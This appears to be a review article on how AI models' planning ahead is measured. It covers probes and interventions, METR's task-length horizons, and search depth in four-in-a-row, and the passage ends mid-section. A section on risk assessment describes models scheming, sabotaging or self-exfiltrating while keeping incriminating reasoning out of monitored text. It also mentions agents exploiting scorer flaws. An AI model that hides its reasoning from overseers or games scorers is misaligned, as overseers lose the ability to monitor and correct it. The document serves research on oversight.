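# When behavioral tests and internal probes disagree about how far ahead a model plans

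## What planning ahead means and how it is measured

An AI model plans ahead when it uses predicted future steps, either its own or a game opponent's, to choose its present one. This ability is usually called lookahead. Researchers make behavioral estimates of a model's lookahead by observing which tasks it finishes, which moves it picks, and how its answers change when someone edits the input. They make internal estimates by examining or altering the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. The two kinds of estimate often disagree about the same model, sometimes because one is wrong and sometimes because they measure different things.

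### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and special characters) and produces one new token. That token joins the end of the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. Each run is called a forward pass, so generating a sentence of forty tokens takes forty forward passes.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers process the information at each position separately (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). At every layer, the model holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position in the text. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in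 its vocabulary, and the next token comes from those probabilities.

Developers train a language model to predict the next token across a vast amount of text, adjusting the strengths of its internal connections when it predicts wrongly. This process, rather than design by hand, determines what the model represents at every layer, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Next-token training gives the model some reward for looking further ahead, because a later word often constrains an earlier one. For example, a sentence that is going to end in "accountant" needs "an" before it rather than "a", so a model that anticipates the noun will predict the article better. How much models look ahead in practice is an empirical question.

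Within a forward pass, information moves up the layers and forward along the text, never back down the layers. A result that first appears in a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model outputs it as a token, which the next forward pass takes as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any long enough chain of serial steps in a transformer must go through the text at some point. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model produces before its answer or action. It is valuable because it serves as working memory, where the model stores intermediate results and builds on them in later passes. Developers train reasoning models to write such text at length, largely by rewarding good final answers without grading the reasoning itself.

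What counts as "long enough" depends on how many layers a token passes through, and some designs increase that number. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. According to *LoopCD* (2026), a model with *p* layers before the loop, *k* layers inside it, *d* rounds of the loop and *l* layers after it stores *p* + *k* + *l* layers but computes through *p* + *kd* + *l*. Huginn-0125 has two layers before the loop, four layers that it runs 32 times and two layers after, so it stores 8 layers but computes through 132. This is still one forward pass for one token, but it allows many more steps of computation that don't appear in the text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the forum writer draganover (2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has this design.

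A model by itself only writes text. It becomes an agent when developers add software, called scaffolding, that carries out its instructions using tools such as a web browser or a file store and returns the results as new input. The model reads the results, writes its next action, and repeats the process until it finishes or gives up. Such agents now browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). An agent can keep a plan in its hidden states, in its written reasoning, or in a file that it reads later. It can also make considerable progress with little or no plan by responding to the result of its last action.

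### When does the model choose "rabbit"?

Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and can end "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model might arrive at "rabbit". It may improvise, writing one plausible token after another and finding a rhyme, such as "rabbit" or "habit", only at the last position. Or it may plan, selecting "rabbit" before writing the first word of the second line and then choosing words that lead up to it. Both processes can produce the same couplet.

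A behavioral test uses only the lines the model writes. A researcher could count how often the model's second lines rhyme and make sense, or replace "grab it" at the end of the first line and see whether the opening words of the second line change as well as its last word. The first test gives a success rate and the second measures how much the text changed, but a model that improvises well might score well on both.

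A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states. Here the researcher would train it to predict the last word of the second line from the hidden states at the line break, before the model has written that line. If its predictions on new couplets are much better than chance, the hidden states carry information about the ending.

In a causal intervention, the researcher changes the model's hidden states and lets it continue writing. When the model is writing a rhyming couplet, activation patching can replace the hidden state at the line break with the one from a run with a different first line. Steering adds a direction to that hidden state or subtracts one from it, where a direction is a list of numbers that represents a concept such as "rabbit". If subtracting the "rabbit" direction makes the model end the line with "habit" and changes the words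 before it, that direction had been helping to produce the original line.

Showing that a model plans requires intervening on its representations, because a probe may be able to predict later tokens even when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of an imaginary model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, yet continuing the series takes no planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* therefore defines planning by two effects that a representation must cause. In forward planning, the model represents a later word or concept, and this representation causes the word to appear somewhere beyond the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words before the planned one so that they prepare for it.

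A model can plan forward to a goal without working backward from it to choose the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A representation of Austin may already be active when the model reads "Texas", and removing it may keep "Austin" from appearing later. But "is" would have come next whether or not the model had planned "Austin", so the plan did not determine that word. *What's the plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that planning succeeds only if the words in between make the planned word more likely.

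To test for planning, Nainani and colleagues look for an internal direction that favors some later word, subtract it at an early position, and let the model rewrite the rest. They count a case as planning only if the subtraction changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the later word, and removes the later word from the text. If the direction matters only at the position just before the word, they call it improvisation. They leave some cases undecided, such as when the steered model writes nonsense, or when the later word already appears in the prompt and the model may simply be looking back at it. The couplet avoids this last problem because "rabbit" doesn't appear in the first line.

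These definitions are deliberately strict, so they can miss vaguer kinds of planning. A model might look ahead only to some animal or an "-abit" sound, and fail a test that asks about one particular word. Hanna and Ameisen partly allow for this by accepting a concept in place of a word. Even so, a finding of "no planning" usually means only that the test did not detect planning for a particular word.

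### Hours, moves and tokens

Researchers use three different units to measure how far ahead a model plans. Much of the apparent disagreement about planning comes from reading a measurement in one unit as if it were in another.

Evaluators who give agents practical work often report a task-length horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses this measure. An eight-hour horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself ran or how many steps ahead it was planning at any moment.

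Planning in games is naturally measured in moves. Search depth is the number of moves ahead that a player considers when choosing a move, and one move by one player is called a ply. A chess player who chooses a move based on her opponent's likely reply and her own answer to it is looking two plies past the move she is choosing.

Studies of hidden states mostly measure planning distance in tokens. If a model already represents "rabbit" at the line break, it is planning about half a dozen tokens ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the same unit in a statistical measure. It measures how much information a model's computation on the opening of a text holds about the token a given number of places later. If the amount stays well above zero as that number grows, the early computation was about more than the next token.

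There is no fixed conversion between hours, plies and tokens. The phrase "rewrite the payment system" is only a few tokens long but may describe a month of work, so a model whose hidden states reach only five tokens ahead could still represent the gist of a very long project. A thousand tokens of boilerplate, however, require no plan. A chess move takes a few characters to write, however many plies went into choosing it. If different groups report that a model has a horizon of eight hours, a depth of three plies and a reach of six tokens, their results do not yet contradict one another.

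Estimates from a behavioral test and an internal probe conflict only if they cannot both be right. They must cover the same model on the same task under the same conditions, including whether the model may write out its reasoning, and measure the same aspect of lookahead in the same unit.

Suppose a model writes couplets in which the opening words of the second line suit the eventual rhyme word far better than an improviser could manage. A behavioral test would then estimate that the model chose the rhyme word at the line break, six tokens early. But suppose a researcher also intervenes on the hidden states at every position before the last, using the most thorough methods known, and the rhyme word never changes. The estimate from interventions would be zero tokens, for the same model and task. Conversely, interventions at the line break might reliably change both the rhyme word and the words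 leading up to it, even though the model's written lines look exactly like an improviser's.

If a probe or an intervention finds no plan, the result applies only to that method and to the layers and positions tested. Likewise, output that shows no sign of a plan may come from a model that plans badly. A negative result contradicts a positive one only to the extent that the method would have detected a plan if there had been one.

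### Why a risk assessor asks

Someone judging whether an AI agent can safely work alone for days will want to know whether the model can pursue a goal over many steps, and whether it can do so without writing the plan down.

Persistence over many steps matters because the worst outcomes seem to need it. Korbak and colleagues give the examples of sabotage and self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control), which both require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They think many of the most severe risks are probably like this, but they leave open whether all are, since an agent trusted with enough access might do great harm in a single step that took little reasoning.

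Whether a model plans in writing matters because overseers read what it writes. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that developers typically have one frontier agent review another's actions and written plans, and that several of the properties that make such review work are weakening. How far an overseer can rely on the text depends on why the model wrote it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without written reasoning from tasks where it only tends to write some. If a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, part of that reasoning has to appear in the text. If the model only tends to write its reasoning, it can stop, for example because training penalizes long reasoning or because it has information that someone is monitoring it. Even when a task requires written reasoning, the harmless part may appear in the text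 and the incriminating part only in hidden states, or the model may use words in a sense that no reader would guess. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model capable of enough unwritten planning could scheme, or work toward a secret goal, without alerting a monitor.

Behavioral tests measure persistence reasonably well, since an evaluator can see which long tasks an agent finishes. They reveal less about plans the model doesn't write down. An evaluator can forbid written reasoning and record what the model can still do, which gives some idea of how much it can work out in its hidden states alone. But this doesn't show whether the same model, when free to write, writes down the plan it actually follows. Finding out requires tools that examine the model's internals, and these mostly measure planning distance in tokens, while the assessor wants to know about days of work.

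The need to look inside models is likely to grow. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) link better next-token prediction and some architecture changes to better reasoning without written steps. They also say that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, can give the model more control over what its reasoning text contains. They call their measures imperfect proxies, but still expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety nonprofit, warns that some designs could quickly make written reasoning much harder to monitor. It is concerned about opaque recurrence, which feeds internal results back into the model without turning them into text, and about agents that exchange hidden states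 instead of messages.

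## How long a task a model can finish, and why that is not lookahead

METR's task-length horizon is the best-known estimate of how long an AI agent can keep working toward a goal. In November 2026 it was about a human working week for the strongest models. The horizon does not measure how far ahead a model looks, because a model can finish a week of human work while choosing each action with very little foresight.

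### From timed humans to a single number

METR first measures how long each task takes a person by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and timing them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, an hour less than the ordinary average.

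These times depend on what the testers earn and what they already know. METR pays $50 to $100 an hour, with a bonus for anyone who beats every other tester. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR expects this to push the times toward a lower bound. But the testers lack the background that someone in the job would have, so METR suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

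Next, the agents attempt the same tasks. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, from looking up a fact to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. METR runs a model six times on each task. An automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and METR reviews the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scorer.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

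*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human the time *t*. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The slope *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. In a 2026 research note, METR writes the same formula as a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. The fitting procedure picks the *h* and *β* that make the model's record of successes and failures most likely. Each task in a large group of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

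Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1. The formula gives it a 20% chance of finishing a sixteen-hour task and an 80% chance of finishing a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. If the slope were 0.5 instead, its 80% horizon would be only fifteen minutes. Real models can also have a wide gap between the two horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's fit gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

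A model can have a 50% success rate near its horizon and still consistently succeed or fail at many individual tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first estimated at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The logistic curve is a convenient summary of results, and a good fit is no evidence about what goes on inside the model. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compares the logistic curve with a formula in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two formulas ranked the models in much the same order.

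### Where the horizons stood in November 2026

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. The longest was about an hour, and the record had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated 14 models on the larger suite and found faster growth, with a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The table gives some of those estimates, plus the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate that Cotra discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

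| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

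GPT-5's horizon is more than an hour longer here than in METR's earlier estimate. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier record, since two doublings at that pace from 12 hours in February take about seven months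 and give 48 hours.

The models did much worse at work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is how models are trained. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has worked well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

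Tests on ordinary work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. METR's tasks are less messy than these. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that METR rates each task on sixteen features of messy real-world work, and that the average task scores 3.2.

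Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap by comparing companies' internal data with horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are less precise than they look, because the extrapolations infer a model's horizon from its score on a general index of capabilities. Still, an error in that step would have to be very large to account for a factor of 33.

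### How firm the numbers are

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the strongest models, but they have the weakest human data. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks in the whole suite lacked a valid measured time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to do it.

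The estimates of task length are rough. In its research note, METR found that about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. Even timed attempts by individual testers were often off by a factor of two or three. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, so these errors tend to inflate the longest estimates. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

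The choice of curve also matters when a model succeeds at many of the hardest tasks. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record had improved. Removing a few odd failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out METR's public tasks, which a model might have seen in training, cut the estimate to about seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the result to something like eight or 20 hours.

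The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, a possible bias that remains untested. Coverage is thin too, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The leading models in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks.

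Nguyen and Fithian raise a more basic doubt about what a given increase in the horizon means. They used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then compared difficulty with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. If human time is an uneven guide even to how hard a task is for an AI, it is unlikely to be a good guide to how far ahead the AI must look.

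### A long task need not require foresight

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *q*, and a single mistake ruins the task. The model then finishes with probability *q*ⁿ. If it gets 99% of steps right, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and if it gets 99.9% right, it has the same chance at about 693 steps. Its lookahead is the same in both cases and could be zero.

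The number of steps a model has an even chance of finishing is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can finish. Under this simple account, if that length doubles every 3.6 months, the error rate must fall about tenfold in a year. The model can improve this fast without planning any further ahead.

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. Its long tasks should therefore have parts that depend on one another. But a step can depend on earlier steps without depending on later ones. For example, someone adding up a long column of figures needs the previous total at every line but doesn't have to think about the figures further down.

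In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models both the plan and the facts they needed, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single step. Accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the text. Written reasoning before each answer reduced this effect. Since every model had the same plan, the large differences in how many steps they could complete must have come from execution.

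METR's data show that real tasks are less uniform than this. If every step of every task carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others, which is also hard to reconcile with a constant risk, since that would give mixed results on every task near the horizon. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

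Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that each agent has a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a human, which would give it a half-life like a radioactive atom's. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's success curves can't establish whether the risk changes within a task or only differs between tasks. If some tasks carry a high constant risk and others a low one, the model will fail most of the long, risky tasks, so its successes on long tasks will come mainly from the safe ones. The average risk will then seem to fall with length, although no individual task gets safer as it proceeds.

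Repeated attempts can distinguish the two. If the risk of failure is constant, succeeding four times in a row at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task, so the horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, that implies that the risk rises during a task.

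This inference assumes that the first half of a long task is no harder than the same steps done as a separate task. Zhao tested the assumption in four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models, on a task whose steps each have a checkable answer. The models worked on the same problem at two lengths, one twice the other, and Zhao compared their accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those early steps when more steps followed. The longer version had longer lists in its prompt, which seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. The drop also appeared when the steps were independent of one another.

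If asking for forty steps makes a model get the third step wrong more often, the model is either paying less attention to the current step or spending less reasoning on each one. This is not a failure to look ahead, because the third step doesn't depend on the fortieth. A model may therefore finish longer tasks because it is better at resisting distraction.

Poor foresight could still cause some failures. A model that fails a task on every attempt may be unable to think several steps ahead, but it could equally be missing a fact or misreading an instruction every time. The horizon does not distinguish between these causes.

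### Keeping a goal in files and feedback

Agents also correct mistakes, which the simple calculation doesn't allow for. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and its tests catch nine out of ten mistakes in time to repair them. Only one step in a thousand then leaves lasting damage, and the agent has even odds of finishing about 693 steps instead of 69. Testing lengthens the tasks it can finish as much as a tenfold cut in its error rate would, again with no change in lookahead.

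Imagine an agent that has to move a large program to a new version of a software library. It first searches the code for every file that uses the library and saves the list. Then it opens the first file, makes the change, and runs the program's tests. A test fails, so the agent finds the faulty line from the error message, fixes it, and crosses the file off the list. At the thirtieth file, it finds that one function now takes its inputs in a different order. It adds a note to the list and corrects two files it had already changed before continuing.

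The job might take a person a week, yet the agent never needs to predict the state of the program fifty actions later. It gets its long-range goal from the saved list and its next problem from the test results. Each forward pass starts from the text that earlier passes and tools produced, so the plan can last for thousands of passes without any hidden state representing all of it. The agent replans after it sees what goes wrong, so it doesn't have to predict problems far ahead.

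In METR's own example of a multi-hour task, an agent debugs a complex system, and each repair exposes further faults that it can understand only if it remembers its earlier attempts. The agent needs a good record of those attempts, but planning ahead is of limited use because the later faults have not yet appeared.

Written plans can still contain real lookahead. Before making its list, an agent might compare two ways of doing the migration, work out in its written reasoning where each would cause trouble, and pick the better one. That is lookahead spread over many forward passes. But an agent that copies a standard procedure from its training data could produce the same list. To distinguish the two, an evaluator could change a fact that matters only late in the job and see whether the agent's initial plan changes. An agent following a standard procedure would write the same list.

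How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many decisions an agent faces. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because agents take fewer actions. They look up fewer things and can often write in one go a program that a person would build by trial and error. An hour that a person spends reading documentation still counts toward the model's horizon, even if the model has already learned its contents. Part of the growth in horizons may therefore come from gains in models' knowledge.

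### When a bad early choice ruins the task

Feedback helps only if it arrives while the agent can still act on it. An agent with enough computing time for one training run has to choose the settings before it sees any results. An engineer who picks the wrong structure for a database may find out only after months of other work depend on it. An email can't be taken back once it is sent. In such cases the right first step depends on events much later in the task, so a model that often succeeds would seem to need the ability to look ahead. This is the best objection to treating task length and lookahead as separate.

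The objection is sound for those tasks, but they affect a 50% horizon only if there are many of them. Suppose some tasks begin with a choice among four designs, only one of which can work, and the agent doesn't find out which until the end. An agent that picks at random and executes perfectly will succeed at a quarter of these tasks. If they make up two thirds of the eight-hour tasks in a suite, the agent will pass a quarter of them and all of the remaining third, which is half of the total. It therefore has an eight-hour horizon even though it has no foresight.

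A long horizon at a higher success rate, such as 80% or 99%, would be better evidence of foresight, or of something that serves the same purpose. To pass 80% of the tasks by the same method, the agent could face such choices in only about 27% of them. METR publishes 80% horizons but says that an accurate 99% horizon would require many more tasks.

It is hard to tell from a single horizon how many of METR's tasks punish an early mistake in this way. METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of messiness, one of which is the possibility of an irreversible mistake. The average score is 3.2, so there are probably few tasks in which such mistakes matter much. The prevalence of automatic scoring also suggests that such tasks are few, because if a computer can check the final answer, the agent can often write a similar check for itself and try again.

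Even repeated success at tasks where a bad early choice causes problems later would not prove lookahead. An experienced engineer may choose a database because similar projects went well with it, without imagining the next six months of work. Language models are trained on accounts of many projects, so they can draw on other people's experience in the same way. Recall should fail when a familiar-looking task has an unusual feature that makes the standard choice a bad one, while foresight should still succeed sometimes.

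The results on judgment tasks give some reason to think that foresight remains a weakness. Designing a good AI evaluation requires anticipating how models will respond and what the results could show, because a proposal can look sensible on paper and turn out to be useless once researchers run it. Poor foresight could explain why the models failed to design even one useful evaluation, but so could poor taste in research questions or not knowing what METR needed.

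A direct test would use pairs of tasks that take people equally long and involve the same steps, but let the model undo its early choices in only one version. If success falls sharply in the irreversible version, the model had been relying on correcting its early choices. The evaluator could then supply the right first choice and measure how much success recovers, to see how much of the loss came from a bad first choice. Zhao's comparison of one problem at two lengths uses the same logic, but varies length instead of reversibility.

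### Horizons without written reasoning

METR's agents can write out their reasoning up to a generous limit. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research instead had models answer easy competition math problems immediately. He used the same kind of curve as METR. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. At that pace, it would reach about nine minutes by December 2026.

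The same model had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes on METR's software tasks, about 90 times as long. Written reasoning and tools surely account for much of the difference, but the ratio doesn't measure their effect, because the tasks and the people used for comparison also differed. Greenblatt's times were for a typical entrant in a mathematics competition, and they were estimates made by Claude Opus 4.5 itself. To measure the effect, an evaluator would have to give the same model the same problems with and without written reasoning.

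Greenblatt also found that recent models answering without written reasoning did better when the prompt repeated the problem several times or included meaningless filler text. The extra text contains no reasoning, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers. An evaluator who tests a model only on the plain question may therefore underestimate how much unwritten reasoning it can do.

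Pachocki and colleagues link unwritten reasoning to better next-token prediction and changes in architecture. These also lengthen the ordinary task-length horizon, but so do reinforcement learning on long tasks and better scaffolding, which may be why that horizon has recently doubled about twice as fast as the one for unwritten reasoning. The horizon for unwritten reasoning could also come to grow faster than the other. For example, a design that runs the same layers many times, as Huginn-0125 does, might extend what a model can do without writing while barely changing its score on METR's tasks.

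The horizon without written reasoning is the more relevant of the two for judging whether a model could plan in secret, but it still doesn't measure lookahead. A model can answer a three-minute problem at once by remembering a formula, or by doing a few steps of arithmetic in successive layers without considering any later step. The result does show roughly how much work a model can do before the first word of its answer, and any unwritten plan has to fit within that limit. Probes applied to models while they reason tend to find lookahead over only a short span of tokens. That is compatible with a horizon of a working week, because an agent can do a week's work in thousands of short stretches and record its progress in a file.

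## How many moves ahead a choice depends on: four-in-a-row

Board games allow a more direct measure of lookahead than software work does. The rules fix what can follow each move, so a researcher can find positions where the right move depends on something several moves later. For example, a move may look strong but let the opponent force a win soon afterwards. A player who judges only the position right after the move will make it, while a player who searches far enough will avoid it. A player can avoid one such trap by luck, but choices in hundreds of these positions show roughly how far ahead the player searches.

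### Depth inferred from human moves

The main human data come from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), in which people played four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line, in any direction, wins.

The researchers wrote a program that imitates human players. It scores each position with a heuristic, a weighted count of patterns such as three pieces in a line with the fourth square empty. In each round of its search, it follows the best line of play found so far, adds possible next moves at its end, scores the new positions and updates the scores of the earlier ones. It discards moves that score much worse than the best one, and it sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do.

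To estimate a person's search depth, the researchers adjust the program's settings to make it as likely as possible to choose the person's moves. They then measure the length of the best line of play the program has found when it stops searching. The estimated depth is therefore a property of the program that best imitates the person, not a direct observation of the person's search.

The program predicted about 41% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it, far better than chance on a board of 36 squares. It also tended to search longer on moves where people took longer, and the squares it considered resembled the squares people looked at. The last two comparisons are important because a program could predict moves well without working the way people do.

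The estimated depths were mostly between 4 and 6 plies, counting the player's own move as the first. When 30 people played over five sessions, their depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, and their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game and fell when players had less time to think.

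The increase in planning depth with practice is more certain than the figure of 4 to 6. Players reported looking less far ahead, and earlier studies also found lower numbers. The program plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones loosely, and it often keeps searching after its decision has settled. When the researchers made it stop once its decision was unlikely to change, the estimated depths fell but still rose with expertise.

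As in software work, a choice made from experience can look like the result of search. If a player avoids a familiar formation on sight and the program lacks that pattern, the program can reproduce the choice only by searching deeper. The link between search depth and expertise also appeared in several alternative versions of the program, although the researchers concede they cannot rule out that players used patterns they didn't think of.

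### Search trees from written reasoning

A reasoning model often writes down the moves it is considering, so it seems unnecessary to infer its search from the moves it plays. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this written reasoning to study the same game in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They ran a tournament in which every pair of the 27 entrants played four games. A few models entered twice, at different levels of reasoning effort. Thirteen entrants, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the 9,696 complete traces from the other 14.

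GPT-5 then read each trace and converted it into a search tree. The first level of the tree holds the moves the player considered making, the second holds the replies it expected from the opponent, and so on. If the player considers playing in the center and mentions two ways the opponent could block, the tree has one candidate move with two replies below it. GPT-5 had instructions to include only moves mentioned in the trace. A person also converted 140 of the traces by hand. These trees matched GPT-5's in maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and matched completely in 75%. Most of the others differed by a single move.

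The trees the models wrote were shallow. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across the models, with a mean of 1.78. The candidate move counts as the first ply, so the models wrote, on average, less than one ply beyond it.

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium, which is good evidence that more reasoning improves play. It is weaker evidence that more search does, because the model may also have used the extra tokens to read the board more carefully. Chen and colleagues also regressed win rate on depth and breadth (the number of candidate moves). Only breadth was a significant predictor (*p* = 0.0025, compared with *p* = 0.82 for depth). But the regression had only 14 data points, and models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so a modest benefit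 from depth could have gone undetected.

The figures of 1.78 plies for models and 4 to 6 for people measure different things. The first counts moves in the text the models wrote, and the second comes from a program fitted to people's choices. A fair comparison would fit van Opheusden's program to the language models' moves as well, ignoring what they wrote.

### Three rules for choosing a move

A model can write out a deep line of play without using it to choose its move. To find out how much of each tree affected the choice, Chen and colleagues compared rules for choosing a move from a tree. Each rule uses a heuristic score *h*(*s*), much like the one in the human study, to compute a value *V*(*s*) for a position *s*. In the table, *s′* stands for the positions that directly follow *s* in the tree.

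| Rule | *V*(*s*) at the end of a line | *V*(*s*) if the model moves next | *V*(*s*) if the opponent moves next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | *h*(*s*) | max *V*(*s′*) | min *V*(*s′*) |
| Myopic | *h*(*s*) | *h*(*s*) | *h*(*s*) |
| Discounted | *h*(*s*) | (1 − *γ*) *h*(*s*) + *γ* max *V*(*s′*) | (1 − *γ*) *h*(*s*) + *γ* min *V*(*s′*) |

Minimax gives each candidate move the score at the end of the line that follows if both players choose their best available moves. The myopic rule uses only the score of the position right after each candidate. The discounted rule mixes the two, equaling the myopic rule when *γ* is 0 and minimax when *γ* is 1.

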